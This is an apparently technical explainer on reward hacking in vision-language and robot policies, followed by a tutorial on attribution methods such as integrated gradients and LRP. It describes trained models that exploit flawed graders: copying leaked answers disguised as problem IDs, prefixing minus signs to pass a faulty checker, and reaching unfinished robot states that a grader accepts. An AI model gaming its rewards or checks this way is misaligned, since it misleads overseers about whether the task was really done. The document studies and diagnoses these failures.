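Under the outcome-only reward, the rate fell from 42.6% to 18.3% as model size increased, but nearly all of the drop occurred by 8B. The 8B and 32B models differed by about three responses on the 320-question test. Adding questions that were neither clearly harmless nor clearly risky raised the 2B model's rate to 48.1%. On those questions, the outcome-only reward gives 2 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering.

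The hacking rate also understates the damage to the largest model. In a separate comparison, the oracle scored responses from the trained model and the reference policy from 0 to 10. Under the outcome-only reward, which ignored the content of the answers, even the 32B model's responses were worse than the reference policy's in 54.9% of cases, and the average score fell by 0.64. With the answer-aware reward, 26.4% of its responses were worse and the average score rose by 0.22.

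The evidence-aware reward, which checks for visual evidence, produced more hacking than the answer-aware one at all four sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Each difference is only 7 to 11 responses and could be chance, though the direction is the same every time. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the reward's word matching, which a model can satisfy by naming objects. On questions about charts, they used a vision-language model to check the evidence instead, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. This fits their explanation, but both the task and the checking method had changed.

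The oracle was a model, Qwen3-VL-235B, with no large-scale human check of its labels. It was given the image, the risk label and a reference answer written by another Qwen model. The answer-aware reward gives credit for words from the same kind of reference answer, which may have made that reward's results look somewhat better. In the chart experiment, the same model checked the evidence during training and served as oracle, so the policy may partly have learned what that model accepts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their rates may inherit the judge's biases.

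### The nut that never reached the peg

Robot experiments can avoid this problem when a simulator records whether the robot completed the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg (the Assemble-Nut task). The policy learned from camera images by reinforcement learning and was not a vision-language policy, but its grader was a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. At every step, the grader received the video and the instruction and output 1 for success or 0 for failure. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the arm never completed the task.

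The researchers attribute this to frequent false acceptances, in which the grader reported success before the nut was on the peg. On clips from successful demonstrations, the grader accepted 5.3% of those in which the nut was not yet on the peg, but only 0.6% of those in which it was. A policy that learns from such a grader can gain more reward by finding unfinished positions that the grader accepts than by placing the nut on the peg.

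Gumbsch and colleagues repaired the grader by having another vision-language model rewrite its instruction, using a few correctly labeled demonstrations. For Assemble-Nut, the new instruction described the nut and peg and required the nut to be fully seated. This instruction removed the false acceptances on the demonstration clips and raised correct acceptances to 14.9%. In further experiments that gave a reward only at the end of each attempt, rewritten instructions raised success on simulated tasks by up to 40%.

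The rewritten instructions can introduce new cues. For a task of pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the rewritten instruction required a small green dot to be visible near the spout, although the original description does not mention a dot. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method could overfit to the demonstrations if the visual conditions change.

Graders built for robotics also make mistakes of this kind. *RoboReward* gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model that developers can use to estimate a robot's progress. The model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was meant to put it on, and two out of five to one that had successfully opened a drawer.

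A low true score does not by itself show that a policy exploited such mistakes. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compares the success a grader perceives with the robot's true success. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini did the grading, failed training runs mostly had high perceived success and low true success, as in Assemble-Nut. With SOLE-R1, a model trained specifically to reward robots, failed runs more often had low perceived success as well as low true success. The grader usually detected the failure, but its rewards were too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from.

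### Opening the wrong drawer

A policy can exploit its grader even while it gets better at the task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They used Robometer, a reward model that scores images of the robot's attempt, and compared it with a reward based on the simulator's record of the drawer. The policies were simpler than a general vision-language policy because they generated movements from the current observations and were specific to one task.

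Before training on either Robometer or the simulator's record, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the upper drawer in 14.1%. Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% for the initial policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

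The usual test of a reward model would have missed this. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy, Robometer scores the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure is a wrong-drawer attempt, the figure is about 54%, barely above chance. The overall figure is high because in most failures the robot achieves very little, and Robometer gives those attempts low scores.

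Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for reward training that penalises drift from the reference policy. If p₀(y) is the initial probability of an attempt y, the ideal trained policy has

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore makes an outcome more common if it scores above the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task those were mostly low-scoring failures, so both correct and wrong drawers became more common. A wrong drawer does not have to score higher than the correct one.

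In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube with a decoy beside it. Luo and colleagues applied the same explanation to the initial policy's attempts and correctly predicted which of three arrangements would lead training to favour the decoy. Training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase them in the other two.

For the repaired reward, the grader scored a new rendering of each attempt in which every object the instruction did not mention was back in its original place. Opening the upper drawer then earned nothing, because the rendering showed it in its starting position. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9.

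### Why the causes were identifiable

Xing and colleagues could attribute the behaviour to the recordings because they had created the correlation themselves and trained without a reward. Adding different recordings then removed the behaviour. The arm also did the other task competently. If it had just dropped the bag, the researchers could not have told whether it was following the camera or struggling with an unfamiliar view.

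The drawer experiment used the same initial policy, task and training method for both rewards. The demonstrations may explain why the robot initially opened the wrong drawer sometimes, but not why this became much more common with one reward and barely changed with the other. The simulator also counted wrong-drawer openings independently of the reward model. Yao and colleagues made a similar comparison between rewards and had a reference policy for each model, but their true score came from another model, so their evidence is less direct.

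Engineers rarely have such control over a deployed policy. Its training may have combined imitation with rewards, and there may be no record of which cues were in the data. Xing and colleagues showed that policies trained on Open X-Embodiment take shortcuts, but even they could not identify the specific correlations those policies use.

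## Cases that are hard to classify

Some policies earn their reward by answering correctly without doing the task. Researchers often call this reward hacking, even when the grader scored every answer correctly. The classification can differ under the definitions of grader exploitation and dataset shortcuts, and it sometimes depends on what the true score includes.

### A video model and shuffled frames

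Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about videos, with a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for using the required format. To test whether the model was using the video, Xu had it answer each of 640 new five-option questions twice, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled. Xu's "visual-hacking score" is the share of answers that stayed the same, and Xu takes a high score as a sign that the model isn't using the video.

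The score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 until about step 16 of training, then climbed to about 0.91 by about step 24. A second run with a different random seed rose over the same steps and levelled off at 0.90.

Xu then changed the reward to penalize the model whenever it answered correctly and gave the same answer to the shuffled video. The table shows the averages after each run had levelled off.

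| Penalty strength | Same answer after shuffling | Correct answer | Correct and same after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The penalty worked less well when it started late. Xu took the unpenalised model at three points and trained it for 50 more steps with a penalty of strength 1. Starting before the climb brought the score down to 0.60, starting during it brought the score to between 0.74 and 0.78, and starting afterwards left it between 0.78 and 0.88. Xu concludes that there is a critical window for intervening, but 50 steps may have been too few. In the 150-step run with the same penalty from the outset, the score rose to 0.89 before falling to 0.67, so the behaviour can fade after it develops.

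### Do the questions need frame order?

An unchanged answer suggests a shortcut only if shuffling the frames should have changed it. Xu's questions come from NExT-QA, a set of questions about everyday videos, and ask about the order or progress of events. But the order of the frames doesn't matter if a question asks what a boy does after picking up a ball and only one of the five options appears anywhere in the video.

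Xu gives 0.2 as the score for random guessing, and the model started far above that. A model that watches carefully can also score far above 0.2, though. Suppose a perfect viewer gets every question right when the frames are in order, and has to guess on the shuffled video only if the question needs the order. If a share s of the questions don't need it, the viewer's score is

s + 0.2(1 − s)

This equals 0.75 when s is about 0.69, so an excellent viewer would be expected to get the starting score if about two thirds of the questions didn't need frame order.

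Other tests suggest that many video questions can be answered without the frames in order. In *Lost in Time*, Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) ran the video model Tarsier-34B on all of NExT-QA. It answered 79.0% of questions correctly with the frames in order and 78.5% with them shuffled. With a single random frame it scored 71.3%, and with only the text 47.6%, where chance is 20%. The model was clearly using the images, but their order barely affected its accuracy.

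The same appears to be true of the temporal questions alone. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) tested several models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, on 300 of these questions. No model was clearly more accurate with ordered frames than with shuffled ones. Across all their test sets, 38 of 41 confidence intervals for the advantage of ordered frames included zero. Those intervals are too wide to rule out a small benefit, and Sadhu and Cooper also warn that the original answer may still be recoverable from shuffled frames.

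Xu's penalty can also reward a wrong answer more than a correct one when a question doesn't need frame order. A properly formatted answer that is correct both before and after the frames are shuffled gets a reward of 1 minus the penalty strength, which is 0 at strength 1 and −1 at strength 2. A wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1.

Xu suggests that accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.55 because the shortcut had inflated it and the penalty removed the inflated part. The penalty may instead have taught the model to give up correct answers. The share of questions that the model answered correctly but answered differently after shuffling rose from 0.04 to 0.17, which could mean that the model was using frame order more. But a model could also avoid the penalty by detecting that a video is shuffled and switching to another option. Since the penalty and the score use the same test, the score can't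 distinguish these possibilities.

A better test would first select questions that depend on frame order. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) counts a question as temporal only if GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro answers it correctly with ordered frames and incorrectly with shuffled ones. Cores and colleagues wrote TVBench, a new set of questions on which shuffling the frames reduces accuracy to about chance. Current models can answer such questions, since Gemini 4 Carbon scored 87.4% on TVBench in November 2026.

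Testing the model without the video would also help. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) compares accuracy with blank frames, one repeated frame, shuffled frames and the full video. Accuracy with blank frames measures how well the model does from the text alone, and the gain from a single repeated frame measures what the appearance of the scene adds. Xu's results show that training made the answers less sensitive to frame order, but they don't show that the model stopped using the video.

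Sadhu and Cooper trained Qwen3-VL-8B on one pool of questions about simulated collisions, either by imitating correct answers or by GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The advantage of ordered frames was 2.8 percentage points smaller after GRPO than after imitation, but the interval ran from 6.6 points smaller to 0.9 points larger. The result is therefore not clear evidence that rewarding correct answers weakens the use of frame order more than imitation does.

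### Medical answers without the image

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about medical images. One had no medical training, one had reward training on medical questions without images, and one had reward training on PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions with images. Each version answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks with the right image, with a plain grey image, and with an image from a different question.

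Training with images raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8% but made answers less sensitive to the image. When given the wrong image, the untrained model changed its answer in 48.2% of cases, the model trained with images in 39.8%, and the model trained on text alone in 50.0%.

Zafar and colleagues go too far in concluding that the model trained with images did not use the image in the other 60.2% of cases. If the question is whether the liver is normal, and both scans show a normal liver, a model that uses the scans correctly will answer "yes" both times.

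The results on PMC-VQA are better evidence. Training on this dataset raised accuracy with the right image from 50% to 57%, which could be chance with only 100 questions. Accuracy with a grey image rose from 29% to 48%, which is much less likely to be chance. A grey image doesn't help answer the questions, so the model had probably learned cues in their wording or answer options.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mirage* how much such cues can raise scores. They trained a small language model that cannot process images on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. On the held-out questions, it beat leading vision-language models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The model could only have used the text, so the benchmark must contain cues that predict the answers.

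Zafar and colleagues blame both the cues in the questions and a reward that checks only the answer for making models less sensitive to images. Their comparison can't separate the two causes, because every trained model had that kind of reward. But the model trained on text didn't become less sensitive to images, so such a reward doesn't always have that effect, and the training data must also matter.

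### What the true score includes

Suppose a policy answers 80% of X-ray questions correctly from the wording alone. When someone rewrites the questions to remove the cues, it answers 30% correctly. If the true score depends only on the answer, the reward and the true score are both 0.80, so the grader gap is zero. The cue drop is 0.50. The policy therefore relies on a dataset shortcut and is not exploiting its grader.

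If the true score also requires the answer to depend on the X-ray, the policy's true score is 0, its grader gap is 0.80, and its cue drop is 0 because the true score cannot fall further. The same behaviour then looks like pure grader exploitation, provided that training reinforced it.

When classifying a case, it is usually better to check only whether the answer is correct. Under a stricter score that also marks down correct answers resting on a shortcut, an answer-only reward would overrate every such answer, so most shortcuts that survive reward training would also count as grader exploitation. The two labels would then do little to help researchers choose between improving the data and improving the grader.

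The stricter score makes sense when the user needs the evidence as well as the answer. A radiologist who asks for a second reading of an X-ray gains nothing from a guess based on how the question is worded, even a correct one. In that case, reading the image is part of the task, so an answer-only grader overrates the guess. Engineers should choose the score before they measure the grader gap, because the choice can determine the result.

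### Rewarding dependence on the image

Several training methods put the stricter score into the reward. The method in *Evidence-RL* (2026) starts with an image region that probably contains the evidence, such as an object. It replaces the model's internal features for that region with an average of the neighbouring features and measures how much the probability of the model's answer falls. It then does the same to other regions of matching size. A correct answer gets a higher reward if removing the likely evidence lowers its probability more than removing the other regions does.

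In one example, two responses correctly said that an unusual car had four wheels. One assumed the standard two at the front and two at the back, and scored 0.11. The other found one at the front, two at the back and a spare, and scored 0.78. A grader that checked only the final answer would have given both the same score.

Qwen3.5-9B averaged about 62.5% across nine benchmarks before training. With the same data and number of training steps, it averaged 73.8% when trained with this reward and 61.2% when trained with a reward based only on correctness. This is good evidence that the reward can affect performance even when the data stay the same. The benefit varies, though, and on Qwen3-VL-8B the method improved the average by only 1.3 points over the untrained model.

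A reward for using the image can also discourage reasonable answers. Some science questions in the tests came with a blank image, including one about whether a cement truck weighs 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The original model correctly chose 20 tons, but the trained model replied that it couldn't determine the answer from the image. *Evidence-RL* presents this reply as the intended behaviour, but general knowledge is a good way to answer that question.

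Another version of the reward averaged the evidence measure over every word of the model's reasoning. The model learned to raise the average by leaving out words that didn't depend on the image, and its reasoning on counting questions shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens. This looks like grader exploitation caused by an attempt to prevent shortcuts. The harm was modest, since this version still improved average accuracy by 10.6 points, compared with 11.3 for the version that scored only the answer.

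*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "reward hacking" for a model getting correct answers from language patterns instead of the image. Its method asks the model to describe the image and then to answer the question again from the description, without the image. If the second answer is correct, the model earns an extra reward. This encourages descriptions that contain the necessary details, but if the question's wording gives away the answer, even a useless description can earn the reward.

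### An answer leaked in the prompt

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* placed the correct answer at the start of each mathematics problem, disguised as a problem ID. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The model learned to copy the ID while writing plausible-looking working.

The paper calls this reward hacking. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) use the same term in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, where they use the same problems to test a detector that clusters gradients. But they also describe such hints as unintended features of the training data and list them separately from faults in the grader.

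If the true score checks only the answer, copying the ID is a dataset shortcut. The ID matches the right answer throughout training but isn't part of the problem, and the model fails when the ID is wrong. Reward training strengthened the copying. Disguising the hint further, for example by writing 12 as 3 × 3 + 3, meant the model took longer to exploit it, but it eventually earned close to full reward. However, training reinforced the copied answers because they were correct, and the grader did not overrate them.

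The same paper includes a clear case of grader exploitation for comparison. The researchers changed the grader to accept any negative number as well as the correct answer. Some models learned to work through the problem as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the result. These answers were wrong but earned full reward, and nothing in the prompt revealed the answer.

The researchers used a different test for each behaviour. To detect copying, they gave the model a wrong ID and checked whether it still solved the problem. To detect the minus-sign trick, they rescored the same responses with a correct grader. Rescoring would not have caught copying, because the copied answers were correct. An engineer who suspects either problem should therefore try changing the input and the grader separately.

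The reward-hacking label fits the paper's own true reward, which also requires sound reasoning, but using it implies that the grader should be improved, which is the harder repair. Removing the ID eliminates the shortcut immediately, whereas a better grader would have to recognise that plausible working is fake. A 72-billion-parameter language model that read the working reached an F1 score of only about 0.7 at detecting copying, where 1 is perfect. In a similar coding experiment, a smaller model scored below 0.1.

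In one variation, a faulty grader accepted negative numbers on only half of the problems, and the researchers reworded the instructions for those problems. A model that used the wording to decide when to add a minus sign would still be exploiting the grader, because it would be using the wording to predict when the grader would accept a wrong answer. Restoring the usual wording would raise the true score, so the cue drop would be negative.

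Wang and colleagues also count guessing on multiple-choice questions as reward hacking. If a model always chooses C because C was the most common answer in training, it has a dataset shortcut, and balancing the options would bring its accuracy down to chance. If it guesses at random, neither "grader exploitation" nor "dataset shortcut" fits. When the true score depends only on the answer, the reward is accurate and there is no cue to remove, so the model is bad at the task.

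### A grader that ignores the picture

A policy can also earn reward because its grader has learned a shortcut. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that score answers to questions about images. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets. Each example in these datasets has an image, a question, a better answer and a worse one. On average, the models scored the better answer higher 91.4% of the time on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, and 68.1% of the time on the other two datasets.

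Li and colleagues found that removing the images from both training and testing lowered the reward models' accuracy on familiar data by only 1.2 points. The POVID dataset shows how a reward model can score well without the images. Its creators made the worse answers by adding false details to good ones, and those details were often irrelevant to the question. A reward model could learn to mark down irrelevant details without checking whether they were true. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on that dataset but as low as 47.8% on another, slightly worse than guessing.

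Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that the longer answer was the better one half the time, and accuracy without images stayed high. Answer length was therefore not the main cue. An engineer who checked only for the familiar bias towards long answers would have missed most of the problem.

Li and colleagues also split the unfamiliar examples by whether a text-only reward model got them right. The ordinary reward model, which had the images, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on those the text-only model got wrong. Some of those examples may just be harder, but such a large difference suggests that the two models relied on similar cues in the text.

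Their remedy trains a text-only reward model alongside the ordinary one and uses it to decide how much each example should count. Let L be the ordinary model's error on an example and L₀ the text-only model's error. The example's weight is

w = L₀/(L + L₀)

If L is 0.3 and L₀ is 0.9, the weight is 0.75. If L₀ is instead 0.1, the text alone is nearly sufficient and the weight falls to 0.25. This gives more influence to examples that require the image. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. The method needs no list of cues, but it can only reduce reliance on text, so it would not stop a reward model from giving higher scores to, say, brightly lit photographs.

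To see how the graders affected the answers a user would get, Li and colleagues had a chat model write 64 answers to each question, kept the one with the highest reward, and had GPT-4o judge the results. Selecting answers with the ordinary grader trained on POVID made them worse, lowering the score on one benchmark from 73.3 to 69.6. Selecting with the reweighted grader raised it to 73.8. The ordinary grader trained on another dataset, VLFeedback, did improve the answers, so a shortcut doesn't always make a grader useless.

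Li and colleagues used these rewards to select answers, not to train a policy. If training on them reinforced an answer style that the POVID grader scores too highly, the policy would be exploiting a shortcut that the grader learned from its own training data. Engineers would then need to repair the grader, not the policy's training data, as they would with a reward model that favours long answers.

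### How to describe a mixed case

In a mixed case, describing each trained model separately is clearer than giving the whole system one label. The description should state what the true score includes, which model relies on a cue, where that model learned the cue, and whether training reinforced outputs that the grader overrated. For a policy trained with the POVID grader, it might read: "If the true score measures whether answers match the image, the reward model has a dataset shortcut from its preference data, and the policy exploits the reward model."

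If the true score checks only the final answer, the leaked-answer model should be described as having learned a dataset shortcut from its training prompts, with an accurate grader. For Xu's model, the evidence shows only that its answers became less sensitive to frame order. Calling this a shortcut would require testing it on questions that depend on frame order, and calling it grader exploitation would require evidence that the reward overrated its answers.

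## How attribution measures what a decision depends on

An engineer has to suspect a cue before testing for it. Xing and colleagues knew to swap the cameras because they had paired each instruction with a camera themselves. Attribution helps find candidate cues when nobody planted one. It takes one input and one output of a model and assigns each part of the input a share of responsibility for that output. For an image, the result is a relevance map, usually drawn as a heat map over the image.

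A very small network is enough to show how this works. Suppose it scores whether the person in a photograph is smiling. The input x₁ is 1 if the photograph has a watermark, and x₂ is 1 if the mouth curves upwards. The network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and adds them to get its output, f:

h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₂

f = h₁ + h₂

For a smiling person in a watermarked photograph, both inputs are 1, so h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and the output is 4. Attribution estimates how much of that 4 is due to the watermark.

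### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. In the smile network, both gradients are 2. Multiplying each gradient by the value of its input gives 2 for the watermark and 2 for the mouth, which add up to 4.

This works because the network only adds things up. In general, a gradient describes the effect of a small change, which can be very different from the input's contribution to the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a simple example:

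f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient gives x no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. The plain gradient could miss a classifier's reliance on a watermark in the same way if the classifier's score has levelled off.

Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

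IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and an engineer can check whether it used enough steps by comparing the total attribution with f(x) − f(x′).

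The choice of baseline matters because the map accounts only for the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. If the baseline is black, any black pixel in the image gets an attribution of zero, since xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. If a classifier relied on a black border around its training images, the map would therefore show nothing on the border.

Attributions are also hard to interpret when inputs work together. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f = min(x₁, x₂) with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between these answers as somewhat subjective. Integrated gradients gives x₂ no credit even though setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0, so an attribution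 of zero doesn't mean that an input is dispensable.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method known as LRP, which works backwards through the network one layer at a time. LRP starts by giving the output a relevance equal to its score. It then divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed.

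Let zᵢⱼ be the contribution of unit i to unit j, which is the activation of i multiplied by the weight of the connection. If Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, the relevance of unit i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The fraction is i's share of everything that went into j. The outer sum adds up what i receives from all the units it fed. In the smile network, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The output has a relevance of 4. Since h₁ contributed 3 and h₂ contributed 1, they receive 3 and 1.
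2. The watermark supplied 2 of the 3 in h₁ and the mouth supplied 1, so they receive 2 and 1.
3. Only the mouth fed into h₂, so it receives another 1.
4. The watermark ends up with a relevance of 2, and the mouth with 1 + 1 = 2.

The total relevance is 4 at every layer because the fractions for each unit add up to 1, so a unit passes on all the relevance it receives. Real networks also add constants, called biases, which can absorb some of the relevance.

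Conservation alone doesn't guarantee a sensible map. Bach and colleagues describe a rule that conserves relevance perfectly but gives every input relevance of the same sign as the output, so it can't show evidence against the prediction. The basic rule can also produce extreme values. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9 to a unit, their sum is 1, and they receive 10 times and −9 times the unit's relevance. Researchers often limit this by adding a small number to the sum before dividing by it, or by counting only the positive contributions.

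LRP therefore has many versions, which can give different maps for the same prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can also give different maps for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input. Gradients and integrated gradients don't have this problem, because they depend only on the function the network computes.

### Reading a relevance map

With the basic rule, positive relevance marks evidence for the output and negative relevance marks evidence against it. In the smile network, half of the score came from the watermark.

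The map explains the score, not the final decision. The watermark alone would give a score of 2. If the network reports a smile whenever the score is above 1, the watermark is enough. If the threshold is 3, the decision requires both the watermark and the smile. The relevance values are the same in both cases, so the engineer has to change the photograph to find out whether the watermark is enough.

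Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, combined the two steps to study the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. The relevance map for a horse photograph was brightest in the lower left corner, where the tag was, which suggested that the classifier relied on it. They confirmed this by pasting the tag onto a photograph of a car, which changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

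### Sending relevance through chosen channels

An attribution map can highlight a bird's head without showing whether the classifier used the colour of the eye or its shape. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) address this in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* by following relevance through selected parts of the network. Each channel in an image network responds to a certain pattern wherever it appears in the picture. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) runs LRP back to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of all but the selected channels to zero, then continues to the input.

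If we treat h₁ and h₂ as channels, sending relevance only through h₁ gives 2 to the watermark and 1 to the mouth. Sending it only through h₂ gives 0 to the watermark and 1 to the mouth. The two maps add up to the ordinary map, and their totals, 3 and 1, are the channels' contributions to the score.

Achtibat and colleagues work out what a channel responds to by collecting the images in which it had the most relevance. They applied this method to a classifier whose map for a photograph of a safe was brightest along a watermark. Several channels there responded to white strokes in written characters. One of these channels was also relevant to other classes with watermarked photographs, such as "whistle", "mop" and "can opener".

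The same channel helped to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it could damage legitimate predictions. Switching off the watermark channels lowered the score for "safe", but the classifier could still recognise that safe, so it had learned the cue but didn't depend on it for this prediction.

### What had to change for transformers

Most vision-language policies are transformers, which divide text and images into tokens. In an attention layer, each token collects information from other tokens. The layer calculates weights that add up to 1, multiplies each token's information (its value) by its weight, and adds the results.

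The original LRP rule suits a unit that adds up inputs with fixed weights, but in attention the weights depend on the input. Early adaptations left out parts of the network. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks. One common approach treats the attention weights as constants and sends relevance only through the values. If the word "cup" affects a robot only by directing attention to the cup in the image, this approach would assign relevance to the image of the cup but none to the word.

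Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, proposed rules for three operations:

- **Multiplication.** When the network multiplies an attention weight by a value, each receives half of the relevance. If a weight of 0.5 and a value of 6 produce a 3 with a relevance of 3, each gets 1.5.
- **Softmax.** This function turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1. AttnLRP replaces it with a straight-line approximation around the current input. A constant term in the approximation absorbs some of the relevance.
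- **Normalisation.** These layers rescale a token's numbers to a standard size. A straight-line approximation would lose nearly all the relevance to the constant term, so AttnLRP passes relevance through unchanged.

The calculation takes about as long as computing a gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, so standard software can compute most of it. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the record of operations that this software already makes, which avoids writing new rules for each type of model.

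These rules are still disputed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's multiplication rule can give different maps for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues made the same objection to LRP in general. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions ignore the information a transformer receives about each token's position. This could matter for a robot that has learned where an object usually is instead of what it looks like.

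### Why attention weights are a different quantity

A heat map of attention weights doesn't replace attribution, because an attention weight only measures how much of a token's value a layer mixes in. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10. The first contributes nothing to the sum and the second contributes 1, even though the first has nine times the weight.

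Later layers may also discard or reverse what an attention layer collects, and information can reach the output by other routes. A layer's attention weights are the same whether you want to explain the answer "cat" or "dog", so they can't show what counted for one answer and against the other.

Several methods for vision-language models combine attention with gradients. *GLIMPSE* (2025) multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, keeps only the positive results, and combines them across layers to produce one map for the image and another for the prompt. The gradient ties the maps to a particular output, but dropping the negative results removes evidence against that output.

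### Which output of a policy to explain

The obvious output to explain in an image classifier is the score for the predicted class. A policy may produce hundreds of words or thousands of joint movements, each with its own attribution map.

For a chat model, the simplest output to explain is the score of one token. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the next token's logit, which is its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. If the model answers "seven" to a counting question, "seven" is usually the token to explain. The whole response would also include many words, such as "there are", that hardly depend on the picture.

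It is often more useful to ask why the policy chose one action over another. A simplified version of Xing and colleagues' robot scores two actions and takes the higher-scoring one. The command is to pick up the snack bag, but the camera is on the left, as it was in all the tissue-bag demonstrations. The table gives invented relevance values for each score and for the difference between the two scores.

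| Output explained | Bags on the table | Left-camera background | Word "snack" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the tissue bag | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Score for the snack bag | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Tissue bag minus snack bag | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The robot mistakenly reaches for the tissue bag. The bags raise the scores of this action and the alternative equally, so they don't affect the choice. A map of the chosen action's score is falsely reassuring because it is brightest on the bags. In a map of the difference between the two scores, the background accounts for the mistake, and the instruction counts against it.

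With integrated gradients, the map of the difference between two outputs equals the difference between their maps, provided both use the same baseline. The basic LRP rule also has this property. An engineer who has maps for both actions can therefore subtract one from the other to get the map of the difference.

Many robot policies generate actions rather than score a list of them. Evo-1, for example, starts with random numbers and refines them over 32 steps into a sequence of 50 future movements. To get a single number to explain, *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) adds up the squares of all the outputs of Evo-1's action decoder over the 32 steps.

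This is convenient, but it measures the size of the output, so a component close to zero has almost no effect on the map, even if a cue is the reason that a joint stays still. For some navigation policies, *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (2026) instead multiplies the policy's planned route by a fixed copy of itself and adds up the products. For a single output, the gradient of that sum is exactly half the gradient of the sum of squares, so it has the same weakness.

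To find out why a robot moved towards object A instead of object B, an engineer could use the difference between the two movements. Let a(x) be the policy's action for input x, and let a_A and a_B be fixed examples of reaching for each object. The number to explain would then be

s(x) = a(x) · (a_A − a_B)

This quantity rises as the action becomes more like reaching for A and less like reaching for B, so its attribution map serves the same purpose as the bottom row of the table.

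### Dividing relevance between image, text and robot state

With a method that conserves relevance, you can add up relevance separately for a robot's camera images, instruction and joint positions, then compare the totals. In the bottom row of the table, the image's total is 2 and the instruction's is −1.

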